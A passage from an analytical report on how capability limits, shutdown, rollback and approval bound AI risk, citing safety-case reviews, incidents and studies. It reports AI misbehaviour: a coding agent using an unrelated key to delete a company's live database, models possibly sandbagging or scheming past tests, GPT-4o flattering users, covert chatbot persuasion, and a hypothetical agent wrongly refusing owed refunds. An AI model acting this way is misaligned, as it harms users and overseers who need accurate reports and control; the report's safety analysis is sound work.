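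If the premises are true, the likelihood of that harm is zero, even for a model with broad permissions. If the premises are uncertain, the argument lowers the likelihood but doesn't cap it at zero. Suppose a model with the necessary abilities would cause a disaster by scheming in 2 percent of years, and tests leave a 5 percent chance that the model has those abilities. The yearly chance of such a disaster is then 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 percent. If disasters that need no special ability happen in another 0.5 percent of years, the total is about 0.6 percent. Better tests that cut the 5 percent chance to 0.1 percent would lower the total only to about 0.502 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from disasters that need no special ability.

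The argument from capability limits doesn't cap severity, although developers usually make it about the worst outcomes. Maximum severity is the worst harm still possible, so ruling out one disaster lowers it only if every other possible harm is milder.

### Harms that need only ordinary ability

DeepMind's case relies on the premise that people under normal workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues looked for counterexamples to this premise in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). The clearest is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on July 19, 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The harm required no stealth, because the update went out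 through a privileged route and ordinary checks missed the fault.

The reviewers' other example, Knight Capital's runaway trading program, is weaker. They define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, but Knight lost less than $500 million.

A scheming model could submit a bad update that looks like an honest mistake, which takes far less stealth than DeepMind assumes. This matters even if DeepMind's case covers only misaligned models, which the reviewers accept was probably the intended scope. A limit that holds whatever goes wrong would have to cover accidents as well as scheming.

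Scale and trust can also turn ordinary errors into serious harm. Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million medical questions a day, gets 1 in 10,000 dangerously wrong, and 1 in 100 people who receive a wrong answer act on it. That harms 10 people a day. A more capable model that made a tenth as many errors would harm one. A capability limit that makes scheming less likely can therefore make some accidents more likely.

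### Abilities that arrive later

An inability argument holds only for the system the developer tested. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's claim covered the language model alone or also the tools, long-term memory and other software that might surround it in use. The difference is especially important when knowledge has been removed, because a model that never saw a virology paper in training can read one if given a web browser, and anyone with the weights can train it on such papers.

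Developers also add abilities on purpose. The reviewers point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so a company whose safety case relies on their absence is also working to add them. The reviewers recommend that such a safety case state what observed behavior would invalidate it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, deals with this in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt. A company that adopts it must repeat its full evaluation at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one it evaluated. Six months may still be too long if a new tool can give a model the missing ability within hours.

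### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that solves 40 of 100 test problems can solve at least those 40, but it might solve some of the other 60 with different instructions, different tools or more attempts.

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server once in 20 attempts on average. A tester who gives it one attempt will probably record a failure, and a capability ceiling inferred from that failure would be too low. An attacker who gives it 100 attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success, and can easily tell when an attempt has worked.

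Testers can narrow this gap by trying much harder. Under METR's template, a company may conclude that a model lacks an ability only if the model robustly fails at a task that the ability would make possible. The company has to match the effort that a malicious person with the model's weights and code might make, which could include training the model on the harmful task, connecting it to the best tools and running several copies as a team. This makes the lower bound a better estimate of the model's real ability, but a cleverer attacker may still find a method that the testers missed.

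The model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't sandbagging, and the reviewers count this among the case's main gaps. They judged that the stealth tests moderately support the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth it would need in real use.

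Tests become uninformative once a model passes nearly all of them, because a perfect score puts no upper limit on the model's ability. This has begun to happen with tests of AI research and development. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best such tests have saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) likewise warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

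### What the outside reviewers concluded

Barrett, Bloomfield and the other reviewers of DeepMind's case used a method from the car industry to judge how strong the evidence ought to be. The method considers severity, exposure and controllability. Severity was high because DeepMind's case was about severe harm. Exposure, meaning how often the system is in situations where a failure could hurt someone, depended on what "internal deployment" covered. It could be high if the term included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. Controllability, meaning the chance that someone could step in and prevent the harm, was uncertain. These ratings put the problem in the class that requires the most rigorous evidence.

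The reviewers found that the case fell short of that standard. Its main claim was too vague, its account of the hazards was limited, and the tests did not adequately support the conclusions DeepMind drew from them. Their verdict is conditional because they applied the standard for deploying a model, but couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment. The case may have been exploratory research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests in unusual detail.

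Their high standard makes sense because an inability argument lowers only the likelihood component of risk. If the argument is wrong, the harm occurs at full severity.

Anthropic also relies on inability. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company acknowledges that they might be stronger than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly with scale.

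METR reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

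The low risk therefore depended on the models not having become more capable yet, rather than on a limit that anyone had set. Other METR reviews suggest that the margin is shrinking. In March, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions "very low but not negligible", and would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

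Once a model has a dangerous ability, protection depends on other safeguards, and these can fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap.

### Measuring general ability with tests or compute

To set a ceiling deliberately, a developer needs a way to measure general ability. METR's template has a "general capability threshold", and a model is under it only if it scores below a set mark on every one of several standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests marks a little below the best models of early 2024 but leaves the exact scores blank. A model under the threshold must also score low on tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and the company must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. A model that doesn't meet all these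 conditions faces stricter testing, not an automatic ban.

The threshold gives reasonable assurance against unnamed hazards, because many people have used models at that capability level for years. It is much less useful to frontier companies, whose models passed it long ago.

Lawmakers have preferred thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Crossing these thresholds triggers duties but doesn't make a model illegal. Compute is easy to define and doesn't depend on how the model behaves during a test. However, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume greater ability comes from larger training runs, while companies were turning to models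 that reason for longer when they answer.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided evidence for that concern. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A ceiling at 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore have allowed most of them. Kaplan also thinks public estimates of their compute have usually been too high, so outsiders would have trouble enforcing a limit without access to a company's records.

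A fixed ceiling on compute limits capabilities less over time as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>26</sup> in two years.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, then:

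> loss = average of −log *p*
>
> perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

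Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they reached a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Perplexity has the advantage of having stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

It also gives warning of sudden acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, loss would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its current level, but at the new rate it takes about four months.

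Kaplan welcomes the data but has three objections to using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces figures from Kaplan's post that compare loss with Anthropic's index of capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
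|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

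Kaplan also objects that companies can change the number by altering how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme example. A model that can never produce the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare figures across companies.

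The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a line predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. By this estimate, a cap would slow progress by about half at most, and companies could still make an 8-point advance, like the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, every 14 months. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies directly to closed models. The slowdown could be smaller if companies moved all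 their effort into reinforcement learning.

Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving AI by any method, including reinforcement learning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work should count, and would rather count too much than too little because companies would relabel their work to escape the limit. Such a limit would close the gap that Kaplan identified, but it would only slow progress, without setting a level at which progress stops.

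### How much a capability ceiling is worth

Capability limits reduce the likelihood of a harm to zero if it requires an ability the system actually lacks. They don't reliably limit severity, exposed population, duration or reversibility, because an ordinary model with enough users or a privileged enough position can still cause a disaster.

A ceiling on general ability is still valuable because it covers channels and hazards that nobody has identified. But nobody can yet show the upper limit of a model's ability. Limits on compute or perplexity restrict only what goes into ability, and tests establish only a minimum. A sensible rule would set a threshold on each measure and stop development at the first one a company reaches, as long as testers seriously try to elicit everything the model can do. Until companies accept something like this, a finding such as METR's, that risk is low because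 capabilities are limited, covers only the models METR assessed, and Anthropic is working to make the next ones more capable.

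## How far do shutdown and rollback bound duration and reversibility?

Shutdown and rollback start work after something has gone wrong, whereas capability limits act beforehand. Shutdown should limit how long a harm lasts, and rollback should limit how much of it is permanent. The cap on a rate-limited system's total harm depended on the time until someone stops it, which has three parts:

> time to stop = detection delay + decision time + execution time

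Detection delay is the time from the start of a harm until someone notices it. Decision time runs from then until someone with the authority orders a stop, and execution time runs from that order until the system has stopped.

Suppose an insurance agent wrongly rejects 40 claims a day. Complaints take 20 days to form a pattern, managers take two days to agree to stop the agent, and engineers take an hour to shut it down. By then the agent has wrongly rejected about 880 claims. An instant off switch would have prevented one or two of those rejections, while halving the detection delay would have prevented 400.

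Shutdown caps duration only if there is a maximum time for noticing the harm, deciding to stop, and carrying out the stop. Operators can test how long a stop takes and set a deadline for the decision, but nobody can guarantee that a harm that wasn't specified in advance will be noticed within a given time. Automatic expiry avoids this problem. If an agent's credentials expire after eight hours, it loses its access whether or not anybody suspects a problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep memories and permissions between tasks, describes a protocol that extends this to sub-agents, whose authority expires within a fixed time once the agent above them stops. Expiry caps the length of one run, but an unnoticed flaw continues if the operator renews the credentials every morning.

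### A deletion that took nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent found another key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to remove the backups too.

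A shutdown affects only what a system would have done after the stop. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was fast, but the deletion had ended more than nine minutes earlier, so switching off the agent would not have stopped it.

The harm lasted far longer than the agent's mistake. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. On April 27 it announced that it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,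 Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

The harm therefore lasted as long as the repair took, about two and a half days, and an off switch could not have shortened that. The data survived because there was a copy that the agent's key couldn't reach.

Railway now keeps data recoverable for 48 hours after software requests a deletion, as it already did when a person deleted a volume through its website (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This works whatever caused the mistake, but only if somebody notices in time. A company notices at once when its live database disappears, but if staff open an archive on one random day a month, the chance that they do so within two days is about 1 in 15. A window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen.

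### A flaw that took three days to notice

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in enough detail to examine its parts separately.

| Part | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The release began on Thursday, April 24, and the problem was clear by Sunday | About 3 days |
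| Decision | OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday | Less than a day |
| Execution | The previous version replaced the new one | About 24 hours |

Shutdown and reversion worked much better here than they could have at PocketOS, because the harm continued only while the model was running. But an instant rollback would have cut only about one day out of five. The change of instructions on Sunday night probably helped more, since OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm immediately. Speed mattered because, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

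OpenAI might have caught the flaw before release. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Because flattery pleases people, this flaw will look like an improvement in any trial that measures whether users are pleased, however many take part. Detection delay therefore depends on whether the operator measures something that the harm makes worse, which is hard to arrange for a hazard that nobody has identified.

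Operators can't count on AI agents to notice or report their own errors, even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had copies of the model Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run, and the failure appeared after another 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch mistakes in time.

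### What it costs to stop

Deciding whether to shut down a system takes longer when more people depend on it. Suppose an agent schedules operations for a group of hospitals, and someone suspects a fault that would cost $400,000 a day if it were real. Stopping the agent costs $50,000 a day in staff time and canceled appointments, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 12.5 percent, and managers may reasonably wait for better evidence. If the hospitals kept a manual process ready that cut the cost of stopping to $10,000 a day, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent. Preparing a fallback therefore makes stopping cheaper and lets managers decide sooner.

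Stopping a system can also cause harm. An agent halted between taking money from one account and paying it into another leaves the money missing from both. Ding and colleagues describe a design that groups such steps so that the system can cleanly reverse a half-finished task. Large services can't always stop quickly. OpenAI took 24 hours to complete its rollback, partly to keep ChatGPT stable. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June took only hours, but it cut defenders off from the models.

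### Four things people call rollback

Stopping a system repairs nothing, and the word "rollback" covers four different kinds of repair:

- **Restoring data** brings back files or records as they were when somebody copied them. This is what PocketOS needed.
- **Undoing an agent's actions** reverses them one by one, for example by canceling a booking or refunding a payment.
- **Reverting a model version** restores the system's earlier behavior from that moment on. This is what OpenAI did.
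- **Recalling a product** removes or repairs copies that are already in other people's hands.

Rolling back a model does not undo what the newer version did. If a user had quit a job on GPT-4o's advice before the rollback, reverting the model would not have restored the job. An agent's stored notes may also survive the rollback, so the old version can keep acting on false information that the newer one recorded. The old version also has its own faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, drawing on New York Times reporting, says that OpenAI went back to a March version that also had problems with flattery.

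The effect of a recall depends on whether owners act on it. If a robot maker issues a correction for 10,000 machines and owners install it on 70 percent of them, 3,000 faulty robots stay in use. No one can recall a model whose weights are public.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

The most careful account of what people can undo comes from *Can You Undo It?*, published in November 2026. An action is exactly reversible only if it meets three conditions:

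1. Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS got its data back, but the deletion met only the first condition. The company couldn't restore the data itself and had to wait for Railway to do it. While it waited, rental firms faced customers whose bookings they couldn't find.

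The third condition is the strictest, because restoring a backup cannot make someone forget what they have read. A message to an outsider therefore belongs in the least reversible class, R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards.

*Can You Undo It?* applies the classes to 536 tools that agents can use. It puts 333 of them (62.1 percent) in R0, which means that they change nothing outside the agent, and 115 (21.5 percent) in R4, which means that their changes cannot be repaired. Rollback matters only for the 203 tools that do change something, and 57 percent of those are in R4.

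These draft labels, which the authors produced with AI help, are shaky. One author rated a sample of 148 tools with AI suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, the reviewer rated the tool less reversible than the draft did. The sample contained all 31 tools that the draft labeled exactly restorable (R1), but the reviewer gave that rating to only two tools. If the reviewer is right, the 21.5 percent figure is too low. One reviewer who saw AI suggestions can't settle that, but the pattern of disagreement suggests caution about any tool that claims to have an undo.

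A single reversibility label per tool may be impossible, because whether an action can be undone depends on the setting. In one of the paper's experiments, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Rollback also depends on how soon someone notices the error, because backups expire. Suppose a clinic keeps its backups for 30 days and an agent begins changing allergy entries by mistake. If somebody notices after 45 days, every remaining backup contains some of the errors. A backup therefore protects against an error only if the clinic keeps it for longer than the error goes unnoticed, and nobody can know in advance how long that will be.

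### Erasing other people's work

Restoring even a perfect backup can do damage, because it erases legitimate changes made since the copy. Suppose a shop takes 500 orders a day and an agent adds 20 false ones. If nobody notices for three days, restoring a copy from just before the mistake removes the 20 false orders and also 1,500 real ones. If somebody notices within five minutes, the shop loses only about two real orders. Slow detection therefore prolongs the harm and also increases the amount of legitimate data that rollback destroys.

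*Can You Undo It?* demonstrates the problem with small test files. An agent edits a file, a colleague edits another paragraph of it, and then someone restores the original. The table shows three ways of restoring it.

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
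| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Does nothing and leaves the decision to a person | Does nothing and leaves the decision to a person |
| Merge the versions | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Does nothing and leaves the decision to a person |

Similarly, in a database test, an agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and deleting the table erased that row too. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against its original state would have passed.

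Undo commands can also undo the wrong change. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, stores work as a series of commits, and the usual undo removes the latest one. In the test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so the undo removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. All these tests used tiny invented examples with one change at a time, whereas on a busy system people would also be making changes during the restoration.

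PocketOS faced the same problem. It had been running on the three-month-old backup while it waited, so overwriting that database with the recovered one would have erased whatever the rental firms had entered in the meantime.

### Undoing actions one at a time

Reversing only the agent's own actions avoids much of this damage. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the standard method, which comes from databases. Engineers split a long job into a sequence of small steps, called a saga, and give each step a second operation that cancels its effect. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a rental car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

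The method fails when no later action can undo a step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. It also points out that when several agents act at once, reversing one agent's steps may require coordination with the others. If one agent books a room and another invites 30 people to it, canceling the booking leaves those people with invitations to a room that is no longer reserved.

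Rollback is also limited when an agent acts through other programs. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows users which of an agent's actions are reversible, which they can compensate for and which are permanent. The system can't roll back the calendars, shops and chat programs that the agent operates. In a study with 37 people, the display increased users' trust and their sense of control over recovery but didn't change the agent's results. Telling people what they can undo is useful, but more trust without better results could lead them to delegate more than they should.

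### Restored agents that repeat themselves

Agent software often saves checkpoints of the agent's own state (its plan, notes and progress) and returns to one after a failure. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent did. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent was supposed to ask a coworker named Alex Turner a question. It instead renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have erased its memory of renaming the account without changing the name back.

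Restoration would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again.

A restored agent may also repeat an action because it has no record of the first one. Suppose an agent pays a $500 invoice and crashes before it saves a record of the payment. The restored agent sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifying key to each request, so that the bank recognizes a repeat. Wang and colleagues explain that this protection is weaker for AI agents, because the model rewrites the request and a key based on the first version may not match the second. A restored agent may also reuse an approval that was good for only one action. Ding and colleagues propose recording irreversible effects and having the restored agent reuse the recorded result. That record has to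 be stored outside the state that rollback restores, or rollback will erase it too.

Research on agents has paid little attention to recovery. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents and found that 27 (6.2 percent) expose any way of rolling back. None reports how often recovery succeeds or what it costs. The share with rollback was zero before 2025 and 9.5 percent among works from 2026. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources, and found access to tools clearly visible in 40 but recovery in only 2. These counts cover only publications, and a company may have good recovery procedures that it doesn't publish. But without published success rates, outsiders can't quantify how reversible an agent's actions are.

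### Approval before irreversible actions

The usual answer is to ask a person before an agent does anything it can't undo. *Can You Undo It?* estimates the burden of doing this. It replays 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and others in which an attacker had planted instructions, to see when different rules would have required asking. In 29 of the successful attacks, the researchers could identify the harmful action.

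| When the rule asks for approval | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions it would have paused |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| By reversibility, with stricter treatment of outgoing data once the agent has read something | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The third rule caught every harmful action with only nine more requests than the second. It caught more only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. When those visits counted as ordinary reading, the number caught fell back to 18. The runs also came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

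The larger problem is the number of approval requests, about 1.6 per run. A company with 10,000 runs a day would have to answer about 15,700, and at 30 seconds each that would take 16 people working full time. In the replay, saving a copy before each change removed only one of the 1,904 requests. An action that the company can undo needs no approval, but few actions were private file changes that a copy could fully restore.

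Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests cause fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend focusing attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, and asking before the action, since a request made after a payment comes too late to prevent it.

Approval also depends on the information in the request. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A manager who saw a request to delete a test volume might well have approved it. The request would have helped only if Railway's software, rather than the agent, had described the volume's contents.

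### A verdict for each mechanism

| Mechanism | Duration | Reversibility | The verdict holds only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Caps the system's own activity | No effect | Somebody is certain to notice within a known time, or the stop is automatic |
| Restoring data | Reduces it | Caps data loss at the work done since the last usable copy | The agent can't reach the copy, and the copy outlasts the detection delay |
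| Undoing actions | Reduces it | Reduces permanent harm | Each step has a working opposite and nobody has acted on the result |
| Reverting a model | Ends flaws that the new version introduced | No effect on harm already done | The old version is safer, and the developer controls every copy |
| Recalling a product | Reduces it | No effect on harm already done | Owners respond |
| Approval | No effect | No effect, but makes irreversible actions less likely | The person sees accurate information and reads it |

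Of the six safeguards, only restoring data bounds reversibility, and only for lost or damaged data. It is also cheap, and an operator can test it by practicing a restoration. A company that already has an off switch would therefore gain more from separate long-lived backups and a delay on deletions than from a faster switch. Backups cannot undo disclosure or persuasion, so protection against those harms has to come before the action.

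## Harms that no combination of these safeguards bounds

Few companies would rely on one safeguard alone. The table collects the effect of all six on each component of risk.

| Safeguard | Likelihood | Severity | Exposed population | Duration | Reversibility | Enforcement assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Ceiling of zero if the harm needs a missing ability | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Testers have found everything the model can do, and nobody adds the ability later |
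| Permission limit | Reduction | Ceiling | Ceiling | Nothing | Nothing | Every route out passes through software that the agent can't get around |
| Rate limit and circuit breaker | Ceiling, usually too high to help | Delay | Delay | Ceiling if the breaker measures the harm | Nothing | One allowance covers all copies, and a halt lasts until somebody deals with the cause |
| Access restriction | Reduction | Nothing | Ceiling on users, nothing for bystanders | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody gets in with a stolen or borrowed login |
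| Shutdown | Nothing | Nothing | Reduction | Ceiling on the system's own activity | Nothing | Somebody notices within a known time, or the stop is automatic |
| Rollback | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Reduction | Ceiling on lost data | The agent can't reach the backup, and the backup outlasts the detection delay |

Each component has at least one ceiling, but the ceilings cover different harms, so a company with all six safeguards can still leave some harms unbounded. Suppose a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine for a child. The chatbot needs no unusual ability to make this mistake and no permission beyond talking. The child isn't a user, the harm is done once the parent acts, and backups can't restore the child's health.

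### One shop with all six safeguards

Imagine an online shop that sells household goods to 2 million customers and uses an AI agent to answer their questions. The shop has set up every safeguard:

- Thorough tests found that the model can't break into computer systems.
- The agent can read and amend only the orders of the customer it is talking to, and can refund each customer at most $100, to the card that paid.
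- All copies of the agent together can refund at most $200,000 in any 24 hours.
- Only customers who have logged in can use the agent.
- The agent's refund credentials expire after three days unless an accountant has checked the refunds.
- The shop backs up its order records every hour, somewhere the agent can't reach, and keeps each copy for 30 days.

The $100 limit alone would allow wrong refunds of up to $200 million. The daily allowance and the expiry cut this to $200,000 × 3 = $600,000 per episode if the accountant spots the problem. If the accountant keeps renewing the credentials, wrong refunds could reach $200,000 × 365 = $73 million a year.

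| What goes wrong | Largest loss | Does a safeguard cap it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $600,000 per episode, or $73 million a year if nobody notices | Yes |
| Damaged order records | The orders taken since the last good backup, about 500 an hour | Yes, if somebody notices within 30 days |
| An intruder with a stolen login sees a customer's address | One customer per stolen login | It caps the number of people, not the harm to each |
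| The agent refuses refunds that customers are owed | About $150,000 a day until somebody notices | No |
| The agent steers customers toward dearer goods | $48 million a year at $2 a month each | No |
| Dangerous advice about a product | Injury or death, in the customer's home or beyond it | No |
| The same fault at other shops | Depends on how many shops use the model | No |

The limits apply only to what the agent does, so they don't cap the loss from refunds it fails to pay. The accountant checks only the refunds that the agent paid, and so misses the ones it refused. The only maximum on this loss is the amount that customers are owed, which depends on the shop's sales.

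Even the $600,000 ceiling holds only if the shared allowance, the expiry and the accountant's check all work. If each works in 95 percent of years, independently of the others, all three work in about 86 percent of years.

### Small effects on many people

An agent that steers customers toward more expensive goods could cost them 80 times as much in a year as the largest refund episode the accountant catches, even though no single message breaks a rule. Nobody has measured how well an agent can do this over months, but there is a good experiment on slow, hidden influence in politics.

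*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

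A percentage point here is a change in the share of people who give one of two answers. Among 2 million users, one point would mean 20,000 changed answers, but public opinion would move by less than a point because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. Suppose 60 percent of the users support the policy and 1 percent of each side switches. Then 12,000 supporters become opponents and 8,000 opponents become supporters, so support falls by 4,000 people, or 0.2 points. If the chatbot's owner wanted everyone to support the policy, the same effect would convert only 8,000 opponents, raising support by 0.4 points. Either shift would matter only in a very close vote.

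The one-point figure is also rough, because the open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the covert one in standard deviations but 21 times in points. By the usual formula, a simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a one-point shift reliably. A company with 2 million users could run such a test, but only on an opinion or habit it had thought to measure.

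Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. A shop's agent may not face this limit, because customers ask it which vacuum cleaner to buy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI, champion debaters and professional canvassers were in conversation, in experiments with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance, and it raised nearly three times as much for charity as the canvassers.

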